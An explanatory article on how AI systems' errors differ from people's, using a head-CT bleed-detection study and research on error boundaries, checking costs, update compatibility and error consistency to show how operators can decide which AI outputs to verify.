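# How AI systems behave differently from people, and how knowing this helps operators analyse failures and check decisions

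## What an operator needs to know about an AI system

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an AI system's outputs and step in when one is wrong. It is a common safeguard in medicine, transport and other fields where errors can hurt people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The person in this role, the operator, uses or supervises an AI system and can accept, check or override its output. The term covers both a doctor who works with a diagnostic tool and a senior colleague who audits the results.

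Every operator relies on a mental model, an idea of what the system does and when it succeeds or fails. People have a lifetime of practice in forming such models of other people but far less with software that learned its task from examples, so they tend to rely on what they know about human error. Researchers study how much AI errors differ from human ones, and whether operators who understand the difference make better choices about what to check.

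### A tool that flags head scans

Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and doctors usually look for it with a CT scan. Hospitals can buy software that flags scans with suspected bleeds so that a radiologist reads them first. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran version 1.0 of Aidoc's software on 2,153 emergency scans at Geneva University Hospitals. The doctors on duty did not see its results. The researchers compared the findings of the software and of the on-call residents (doctors still training as radiologists) with senior radiologists' final reports, which recorded bleeding in 331 scans.

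The software flagged 278 of the 331 scans with a bleed, a sensitivity of 84%. It also flagged 101 of the 1,822 scans without a bleed, a specificity of 94.4%. The residents did better on both measures, with a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 99.6%.

The lists of errors are more useful to an operator than these totals. Of the 53 bleeds that the software missed, 27 were subdural haematomas (blood collecting beneath the brain's outer membrane), most of them only 2 to 5 mm thick. It found only two of the eight chronic subdural haematomas, in which the blood is older and shows up less brightly. Its false flags included 35 on thickened folds of the membrane, 16 on dense masses, 10 on calcium deposits and 10 on ordinary blood vessels. According to the researchers, radiologists easily recognise these. But the software flagged six of the twelve bleeds that the residents missed.

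Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. A doctor who accepts a false flag may stop a patient's blood thinners or withhold a clot-dissolving drug from someone with a stroke. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct outputs. A doctor who has seen too many flagged calcium deposits may dismiss the flag on a real bleed. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The Geneva study could not measure reliance because it tested the software alone, without showing doctors the flags.

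### From training data to a flag

A classifier of this kind is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers collect scans that experts have labelled "bleed" or "no bleed". For each scan, the function returns a score between 0 and 1, and a training program measures the gap between the score and the label. The program shifts the parameters slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. Afterwards, the developers typically freeze the parameters and choose a threshold, *t*. In the hospital, the software computes a score *p* for each new scan and raises a flag if *p* ≥ *t*. Lowering *t* catches more bleeds but also raises more false flags.

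Nobody in this process writes down what a bleed looks like. In rule-based automation, by contrast, a programmer might instruct the computer to flag every region above a certain size whose density lies in a certain range. When that program errs, an engineer can find the rule responsible and work out which other scans would trigger the same mistake. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, points out that machine learning leaves no such distinct logic to inspect, and that even developers often do not know which features a system uses. Operators therefore build their mental models of the system from experience, and these models are often wrong. Gaube and colleagues (2026) still count opacity among the main obstacles to oversight, both for general-purpose models and for agents that carry out several steps on their own.

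The function a system learns also depends on its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data the system now receives. Scans taken after brain surgery are a likely example. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (2023) describes a 69-year-old man whose surgeons had removed a pituitary tumour. The software flagged an acute bleed on his routine follow-up scan, but he had none. Such tools are less accurate on postoperative inpatients, according to the same report. A shortage of postoperative scans in the training data could explain this, but the report's two case histories cannot establish the cause.

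### Why habits for judging colleagues may not carry over

For *Hello AI*, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations and what its designers had optimised it for, as well as the reasons for a particular prediction. They likened this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. Clinicians who detect melanoma, interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, variously compared AI to a more expert colleague, a peer and a less expert colleague.

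When a radiologist reads an image, her colleagues have more than her answer to help them judge whether she is right. She may pause over a difficult image, and sometimes she says "I don't know". Her department knows that she is better at identifying strokes than tumours, and that her readings deserve a second look at the end of a night shift. These cues all depend on facts about people.

An AI system's output may not show hesitation. The Geneva software returned a yes or a no, with a coloured overlay on the suspect region, so a scan that barely passed the threshold got the same flag as one with a score near 1. Some products display the score, but it helps the operator only if it matches how often the system is right. Fluent text creates a similar problem. Endsley observes that people judge information by its source, its age and any conflicts within it, and that a confident answer in natural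 language can hide all three. Her example was ChatGPT in 2023. Chatbots now often add links and expressions of doubt, which help operators judge an answer, provided that the doubt appears where the errors are.

An AI system's areas of competence are even harder to infer. A radiologist who spots a bleed that others overlooked will rarely mistake a calcified artery for a bleed, since both judgements draw on the same training and knowledge of anatomy. The Geneva software spotted overlooked bleeds but also made that mistake. An operator who concludes from its six good catches that it must be reliable on easy scans is making the error of human projection, which is the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI system. *Failure to Launch*, a guide from the US research organisation MITRE, lists the expectation that automated systems will act as people do among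 the causes of "automation surprise", when a user asks what the machine is doing now. Human projection is sometimes correct, which may be why it persists. Small bleeds, for example, were difficult for both residents and the software.

Software does not tire, so the time of day does not help predict its accuracy. Other circumstances do affect accuracy, sometimes in unexpected ways. In Geneva, the software found 94.1% of bleeds when doctors had ordered the scan for a suspected blocked artery, but only 80.6% when they had suspected a bleed. The residents found between 96% and 97% in both groups. Pedrini and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that the group with suspected bleeds may have included more old bleeds.

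A new version can also change a system's accuracy, so an operator's experience with one version may mislead them about the next. Aidoc's public fact sheet *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)* lists a version released in May 2022, and the US regulator cleared another submission under the BriefCase-Triage name in May 2026 (FDA, 2026).

A classifier with two possible outputs returns one of them for every scan, even a scan unlike anything in its training data, because it has no output for "I don't know". Designers can add a third output that refers the case to a person. If they don't, the operator has to judge which results to doubt.

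### Behaviour, design and conditions

The useful things for an operator to know about a system are how it behaves, how it is built, and what conditions it was made for.

Operators can learn to predict an AI system's errors by counting past ones, as the Geneva researchers did, without a theory of how the software works. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which covers scans read for a British teleradiology company, attributes 21 of 69 false flags to patient movement, 15 to tumours and 14 to calcified structures. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, calcium accounts for 16 of 46 false flags. These patterns recur from hospital to hospital, but overall accuracy varies widely. Pedrini and colleagues list published sensitivities for the Aidoc software ranging from 68.2% to 92.3%. An operator can therefore rely more on another hospital's list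 of typical errors than on its overall accuracy figure.

Knowing how a system is designed helps operators explain its errors and so anticipate cases that nobody has counted yet. The Geneva software found 69.2% of bleeds confined to one site and 95.2% of those at several sites. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that the software needs to mark only one site for the whole scan to count as positive. If it had a 69.2% chance of catching each site independently, it would flag 1 − 0.308², or about 91%, of scans with two sites and about 97% of scans with three. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since patients who bleed in several places may also have larger bleeds. The false flags suggest that brightness drives the score, because nearly all the structures involved are dense and look bright on a scan, as fresh blood does. If so, surgical material should cause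 false flags too, and a few of the Geneva errors did involve it. However, the researchers inferred all this from the software's outputs and did not examine its internal workings.

Operators can better judge what to check if they know a system's operating conditions, which are the circumstances in which its makers designed and tested it to work. The FDA cleared BriefCase for head CT scans without contrast dye, in patients aged 18 and older, and only to flag suspected bleeds so that specialists can prioritise their work. A scan outside these limits should get a full check whatever the software returns. (The Geneva study included patients aged 16 and older.) The stated purpose matters as much as the patient group. BriefCase is not cleared to rule out bleeds, and in Geneva about 3% of the scans it left unflagged contained one.

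### Older warnings from human-factors research

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described much of this predicament before machine learning was in common use. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but leave them with the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators must then watch the system and take over in an emergency, with skills that fade through lack of use. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. She also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do.

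She proposed that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that where a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The head-scan software does neither. When it misses a 3 mm bleed, the scan looks exactly like a healthy one in the queue, and its learned function offers no chain of reasoning to retrace.

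Operators can rely on automation too much or neglect it, errors that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the standard names misuse and disuse. Misuse leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and false alarms commonly cause disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the cases the system examines. The Geneva figures illustrate the effect. Among patients whose doctors suspected a bleed, 20.1% had one, and about 79% of the software's flags were correct. Among those scanned for other conditions, such as tumours, 9.6% had a bleed and only about 54% of the flags were correct, though the software found a larger share of the bleeds in that group. An operator who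 works mainly with the second group will see nearly one false flag for every true one, and could easily conclude that the software is worthless.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, is closely related to misuse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions from a purported AI system, some of which were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

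Knowing about the danger may not be enough either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with earlier decision aids, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and gives attention a central role in it. This limits what any mental model can do. A radiologist may know that the software misses thin subdural bleeds, but this will not help the patient unless the radiologist looks along the membrane on a scan the software has not flagged.

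## Why predictable errors make checking worthwhile

Looking along the membrane on every unflagged scan takes time, and a radiologist who checks everything gains little from the software. Operators therefore have to choose which outputs to check. Simple mathematical models of this choice describe an operator who either accepts an output or spends effort checking it. In these models, a system that makes more errors can leave the operator better off than a more accurate one, provided the operator can predict where the errors will occur.

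### The error boundary and the operator's guess at it

The error boundary is the division between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as a function. If *x* is an input, such as a head scan, and *h*(*x*) is the system's output for it, the error boundary is

*f* : (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {T, F}

where T marks a correct output and F a wrong one. A classifier also has a decision boundary, which separates the inputs it flags from those it doesn't. Anyone who can run the software can trace its decision boundary. Tracing the error boundary also requires the right answers, which the Geneva researchers took from the senior radiologists' reports.

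The operator's mental model is a guess at this function:

*m* : *x*′ → {T, F}

Here *x*′ stands for the features of the case the operator can see, and T means the operator trusts the system on such a case. Overreliance occurs where *m* gives T and *f* gives F, and underreliance where *m* gives F and *f* gives T.

This definition of a mental model is narrow, because the function *m* covers only when the system errs. Many researchers also use the term to mean a person's idea of how a system works, and *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, describes its use as fragmented.

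The operator and the system often have different information. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take her medicine, a fact missing from her electronic record, while the system may have her latest test results. The doctor then has to describe the system's errors in terms the system does not use.

### What makes a boundary learnable

Bansal and colleagues argue that two properties make an error boundary easier for people to learn. One is parsimony, which means that a short description covers the errors. Suppose a classifier predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, and errs only on young patients with low blood pressure. A single clause with two conditions describes those errors. If the classifier also errs on old patients with high blood pressure, the description needs a second such clause.

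An operator also has more descriptions to consider when more features are visible. Three yes-or-no features allow 12 possible clauses of two conditions, and ten allow 180.

The other property is low stochasticity, which means that errors recur under the same conditions. Two probabilities measure it: the chance of an error when a case fits the description, and the chance when it does not. If the description separates errors from successes perfectly, these are 1 and 0. If they are 0.85 and 0.15, the operator will see the system succeed on some cases that fit and fail on some that don't, and may never work out the pattern.

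Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a boundary may be stochastic. Developers may have chosen a simpler model that misclassifies some cases near its decision boundary. The outcome may depend partly on chance, or on something nobody recorded. Or the errors may follow a feature that the operator cannot see, in which case they only look random and a better-informed operator could predict them. The Geneva software's false flags would seem to follow no pattern to a clerk who sees only a list of flagged patients, but a radiologist who opens the images can see the calcium.

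To guide checking, a feature also has to be known before the check. "Thin subdural bleeds" is a short and fairly accurate description of what the Geneva software missed, but a radiologist cannot tell whether a scan contains one without examining it. The patient's age, the reason for the scan and any history of surgery are available beforehand.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails predictably on specific tasks and the other fails at random. To measure this difference, they run each task several times, find the success rate *s* for each, and average (2*s* − 1)² over all tasks. Of two agents that are both 50% accurate, one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

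An operator must be able to recognise the tasks on which an agent fails, even if the agent scores highly overall. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately whether an agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that accuracy rose but overall reliability, which includes this measure and tests of robustness, improved only slightly.

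### When a check pays

Let *p* now stand for the chance that an output is wrong, given everything the operator can see before checking. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong output that nobody catches, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one.

An operator who accepts the output expects to lose *p* × *L*. An operator who checks it pays *c* and still loses *L* if there is an error and the check misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

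*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

or, put as a threshold, when *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*). If a check costs 2, an uncaught error costs 30 and a check catches 90% of errors, the threshold is 2 / 27, or 7.4%.

The rule assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. That is reasonable if checking means looking for a specific fault, but less so if the operator redoes the whole task. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, work out the threshold for an operator who either accepts the recommendation or solves the case unaided. In the notation used here, an operator who is right with probability *a* should redo the case only when

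*p* > (1 − *a*) + *c* / *L*

If the operator redoes the work and is right 90% of the time, the threshold rises from 7.4% to 16.7% at the same costs, because the operator will get some cases wrong that the system had right. A targeted check is therefore worthwhile for many outputs that are not worth redoing.

Sometimes an operator can also discard an output without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers someone who has an easily obtained score for each output and can run a more reliable check that takes more resources. The paper proves that, if this check does not take too many resources, the best policy is to reject outputs that score below one cut-off, accept those above a higher one, and check those in between.

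### A less accurate system that costs less

Suppose an operator handles 1,000 decisions with the costs given above and can choose between two systems. System A makes 50 errors, scattered at random. System B makes 70 errors, but 63 of them are in a group of 100 cases that the operator can recognise in advance.

Each of System A's outputs has a 5% chance of being wrong. This is below the 7.4% threshold, so checking is not worthwhile for any of them, and the operator loses 50 × 30 = 1,500.

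With System B, a case in the group has a 63% chance of being wrong, compared with less than 1% for any other case, so the operator should check the whole group and nothing else. The 100 checks cost 200. On average, they catch 56.7 of the group's 63 errors, and the 6.3 they miss cost 189. The seven errors outside the group cost another 210, which brings the total to 599.

| | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only the group |
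|---|---|---|---|
| System A: 50 errors, scattered | 1,500 | 2,150 | no such group |
| System B: 70 errors, 63 in one group | 2,100 | 2,210 | 599 |

An operator who does not know about the group sees only that System B is wrong 7% of the time. That is just below the threshold, so this operator does best to check nothing and loses 2,100, which makes System A the better choice. Knowing which cases to check saves about 1,500, as much as the loss with System A.

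The group does not have to match the errors this closely. If it contained *k* of the 70 errors, checking it would bring the total cost to 2,300 − 27*k*, which is less than 1,500 once *k* reaches 30. An operator can therefore gain a lot from checking the cases a description picks out, even if most of them are not errors, provided that errors are much more common among them than elsewhere.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI models that get one question right and a similar-looking one wrong. Their value to users depends both on their average quality and on whether users can find the areas where they are reliable.

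Developers might therefore accept a small loss of accuracy to make a system more predictable. Bansal and colleagues tried something close to this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They trained classifiers to do well on cases where a user would accept the recommendation, and gave less weight to cases the user would solve unaided. The expected payoff, calculated from the probabilities the classifiers assigned, rose on three of four real datasets, but the payoff from the actual outcomes fell on all four. This training method did not deliver the benefit, though the argument for predictable errors may still be sound.

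### When people choose the questions

People who use a large language model, a text-trained system that can answer questions on almost any subject, choose what to ask it, whereas a radiologist has to read whatever scans come in. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) includes users' choice of questions in its measure of performance.

Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. This is the error boundary written as numbers. A conventional benchmark gives each question a fixed weight *w*(*x*), and the model's score is

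Σ *w*(*x*) × *r*(*x*)

In use, the weight of a question is how often people put it to this particular model, which depends on what they think the model can do. Performance in use is

Σ *u*(*x* | model) × *r*(*x*)

Vafa and colleagues say that one model dominates another if it correctly answers every question that the other does. A dominant model can never get the lower score on a benchmark, whatever weight each question has. It can score lower in use, because people may ask the two models different questions. Suppose the dominant model gets some question *z* wrong and the weaker model gets some question *z*′ right. If people ask the dominant model only *z* and the weaker model only *z*′, the dominant model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1.

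This proves that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely, because the proof lets people choose questions in any way, even ways that make no sense. Vafa and colleagues also give an example with a more believable user. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A broader model can answer every question in arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying the narrow model, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, asks it nothing else, and gets no wrong answers. After seeing the broader model solve advanced problems, the user assumes that it can do all of mathematics and asks it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

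The user's mistake is human projection, because a person who has mastered multivariable calculus can almost certainly do the single-variable kind.

The broader model leaves the user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. With 100 questions of each kind, the broader model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the narrow model gives 100 right answers and leaves the other 200 questions to the user. In the framework of Vafa and colleagues, someone who weighs a wrong answer α times as heavily as a right one should use a model only if its chance of being right is at least α / (1 + α). That threshold is 50% if the weights are equal and 95% if a wrong answer weighs 19 times as much.

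### When an update makes the operator's knowledge wrong

An operator's knowledge of a group like the one in System B may hold for only one version of the software. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she may make wrong decisions about some of these patients.

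Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if the new version is right on every case that the old version got right. It is locally compatible with a particular user if this holds for the cases on which the user trusts the system. Few updates meet the global standard fully, so they also define a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

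A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. An update with a high score can still raise the operator's costs sharply. Suppose that an update to System B cuts its errors from 70 to 40, all on cases that the old version got right, and that 36 of them fall in a new group of 100. Accuracy rises from 93% to 96%, and *C* is 890 / 930, or about 0.96. An operator who keeps checking the old group now pays 200 for checks that find nothing and loses 1,200 to the 40 errors, so the total cost rises from 599 to 1,400. Checking nothing would cost only 1,200, so the operator's outdated knowledge is worse than no knowledge. An operator who learned about the new group could reduce the cost to 428.

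Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility scores, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions at predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Performance improved on all three tasks, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. These were small classifiers first trained on very little data, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a typical update to a current product changes. But they show that ordinary training does nothing to preserve what the old version got right.

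Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these experiments, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced accuracy noticeably. Developers can also tell operators where the new errors are, but none of these formulas accounts for that.

### Where the assumptions fail

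The checking rule assumes that the costs are known, that the check catches every error equally well, and that the system is stable. In practice, any of these assumptions can be wrong.

Whether System B is cheaper depends on how much an uncaught error costs. If an error costs 300 instead of 30, every output is worth checking with either system. System A, which is more accurate, then costs 3,500 and System B costs 4,100. If an error costs only 3, no output is worth checking, and System A is again cheaper. With the other figures unchanged, System B is cheaper only when an error costs between about 5.5 and 217. Predictable errors matter most when operators can check some outputs but not all. Where a single error could be catastrophic, accuracy and thorough checking matter more.

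Operators also have to estimate *p*, and their estimates can be too low or too high. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates the time lost to such mistakes when a worker checks AI drafts. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with one that slips through takes ten hours. If the draft is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a worker who thinks the error rate is ten times lower than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task. A worker who thinks it is ten times higher loses about seven minutes. Lijo also gave an AI reviewer an error rate that was ten times too low. The reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate.

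The chance *d* of catching an error depends on the operator's effort, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this link in its model. In Lijo's example, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86%, and eleven and a half minutes finds 90%. Hurrying a check saves time but lowers *d*.

A check is also less useful if the operator tends to miss the same cases as the system. In Geneva, the residents missed 3.6% of all bleeds, but six of the 53 (11%) that the software missed. For a resident who rechecks unflagged scans, *d* would be about 0.89 rather than 0.96, the residents' overall sensitivity.

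*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence helped them decide when to follow it, but did not make their final predictions significantly more accurate. One explanation is that the cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people.

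The same problem arises when one AI system checks others. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of AI workers that vote on each case. Each worker is wrong 20% of the time on ordinary cases, but one case in ten involves a shared failure that raises this to 80%. The majority is wrong in 11.6% of all cases. If a verifier checked every case and erred 2% of the time on both kinds, the overall error rate would fall to 2%. But if it erred 2% of the time on ordinary cases and always failed on cases with the shared failure, the overall error rate would be 11.8%, slightly higher than with no checking.

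**Stability.** An agent that works in steps uses each output as the input for the next step, so *p* depends on the quality of earlier checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of faulty outputs in a long chain of such steps. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error and nobody checks, the share approaches 100% because no errors are removed. A check that catches half of the inherited errors at each step keeps the share to about 9.5%. An operator who applies the simple rule to each step separately, treating *p* as fixed, can badly underestimate the value of early checks.

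Operators have to check a system to learn whether it is reliable enough to leave unchecked. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below this threshold, an operator would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. After an update, those results describe the previous version of the system.

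## Tests that give people and AI systems the same tasks

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders warn that experience with people can be a misleading guide to where an AI system will fail. It is also the easiest guide for an operator who has not yet checked hundreds of the system's outputs. Schneier and Sanders observe that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when tired, and often admit when they don't know something. Schneier and Sanders say that large language models err at seemingly random times and on all topics alike, and are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

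They also list AI errors that look human. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it can change people's answers in opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people.

These examples don't show how common each kind of error is. To find out, researchers give people and AI systems the same items and compare which ones each group gets wrong.

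### Measuring how far errors overlap

Error consistency measures how much two decision makers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. This correction is needed because two decision makers who are usually right will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the measure to compare people with image classifiers.

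Suppose the two are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and their errors are independent. The chance that they are both right or both wrong on an item is

*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

If *o* is the share of items on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement. It is 1 if both err on exactly the same items, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

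If both are 90% accurate, *e* is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If *o* is 0.92, κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Out of 1,000 items, each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 items. But an *o* of 0.92 means that on 80 items just one of them is wrong. Each accounts for 40 of those, so both are wrong on 60 items.

Suppose one of them is an AI system and the other is an operator who checks its outputs by redoing the work. If their errors were independent, the operator would catch 90 of the system's 100 errors. With a κ of 0.56, the operator catches only 40, because the operator also gets the other 60 items wrong. Human-like errors are therefore easier for an operator to predict but harder to catch. The operator may not expect an error that no person would make, but will usually notice it when looking at the output.

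The Geneva study of head scans gives enough figures to calculate κ for a system in medical use. The software and the residents missed six of the same bleeds, compared with about two expected if their errors were independent, which gives a κ of 0.13. The residents made so few errors that κ could have reached only 0.33, even if the software had missed all 12 of the bleeds that they missed.

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that people and image classifiers of the time shared errors only slightly more often than chance predicts, while different classifiers shared many errors with one another. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people and found that training on far more images often made a model's errors more like people's, though a substantial gap remained. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*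 (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) recalculated such results with confidence intervals. The difference between people and models remained, but many of the reported differences between models could have been noise.

### Whether human difficulty predicts AI errors

Human projection works if AI systems fail mostly on the items that people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They gave three families of language models (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM) tasks that included addition, anagrams, and questions about geography and science, and rated how difficult each item is for people.

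The models did better on questions that people find easier. But even the largest models, with extra training to follow instructions, made some errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. People who judged the models' answers accepted wrong ones roughly 10% to 40% of the time, so even with human supervision, some errors on easy questions went uncaught. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

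Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested newer models on mathematics questions from South Korea's national university entrance exam. For 339 questions from the 2014 to 2025 exams, they had the percentage of students who answered wrongly, based on results from hundreds of thousands of examinees. Models that could reason at length before answering were right on 83.0% of the questions that at most half of the students missed, 69.7% of those of medium difficulty, and 58.6% of those that more than three quarters of the students missed. Student error rates are therefore a real but imperfect guide to where these models fail.

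Park and colleagues also fitted a line for each model that relates its error rate on a question to the students' error rate. A slope of 1 means that the model's error rate rises by one percentage point for each point that the students' rises. GPT-5.1 had a slope of 0.74 with little or no reasoning and 0.14 with reasoning. A model that makes few errors cannot have a steep slope, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning makes the model's errors less like people's. Even with a slope of 0.14, the predicted error rate is seven percentage points higher on a question that 80% of students missed than on one that 30% missed, which is a large difference for a model that got only 6.8% of all the questions wrong. The line is only a rough guide, though, since it gives a negative error rate for any question that fewer than about 67% of students missed.

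The students' results predict less about an individual model than about models in general. To compare models, Park and colleagues calculate the share of questions on which a model has a higher error rate than the students. They do this separately for hard questions (*H*) and easy ones (*E*), with reasoning off and on, and combine the four shares into one measure:

DRG = (*H*off − *H*on) − (*E*off − *E*on)

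The value is positive when reasoning helped more with hard questions, relative to the students, and negative when it helped more with easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +24.3 points and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored −4.0, although the two reached similar accuracy. An operator who switches between them may therefore need to relearn where the system is weak. However, the measure shows where reasoning improved results and does not directly show where errors remain.

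Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a weaker link between human and AI difficulty. They gave 21 models questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Real students had already tried all the questions. To measure how hard each question was for the models, Li and colleagues used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a test taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

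1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

(Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms.) The researchers then compared the order of difficulty for models with the order for students. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in SAT mathematics.

The figure in medicine is low because at least 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, which left little variation to compare. Many questions that are hard for people were easy for models, including 70.4% of the third of medical questions that were hardest for people.

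Of the third of questions that people found easiest, only 0% to 1.3%, depending on the exam, were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. This figure should be much higher if AI errors were unrelated to how hard people find a question. But it leaves out easy questions that only one or a few models got wrong, and an operator who uses a single model would still meet those errors.

### What models estimate to be hard for people

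A model can answer questions well and still be poor at judging how hard people find them. Li and colleagues showed models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard it would be for students. The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-5 answered between 92% and 98% of the questions correctly on the four exams, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34. GPT-4.1, an older model, had the highest correlation, at 0.44.

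The models were also poor at imitating weaker students. When Li and colleagues told them to answer as a student with limited knowledge, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. An operator who asks a chatbot which parts of a task a trainee would struggle with should therefore treat the answer as a guess.

These difficulty estimates are also weak predictors of a model's own errors. When a question the model had failed was paired with one it had solved, the model rated the failed question as harder in about 56% of pairs on average, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 reached 67%. Li and colleagues conclude that models lack insight into their own limits. The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the models were rating difficulty for students and were shown the correct answers. A model's stated confidence in its own answer might predict its errors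 better or worse.

### Errors on tasks that people find easy

The errors that Schneier and Sanders call weird do occur, and some researchers have designed tests to find them. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested 39 combinations of model and settings on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the player lists words of at least four letters that use only those letters and include a specified one. The newspaper's figures show how many of 10,000 players found each word.

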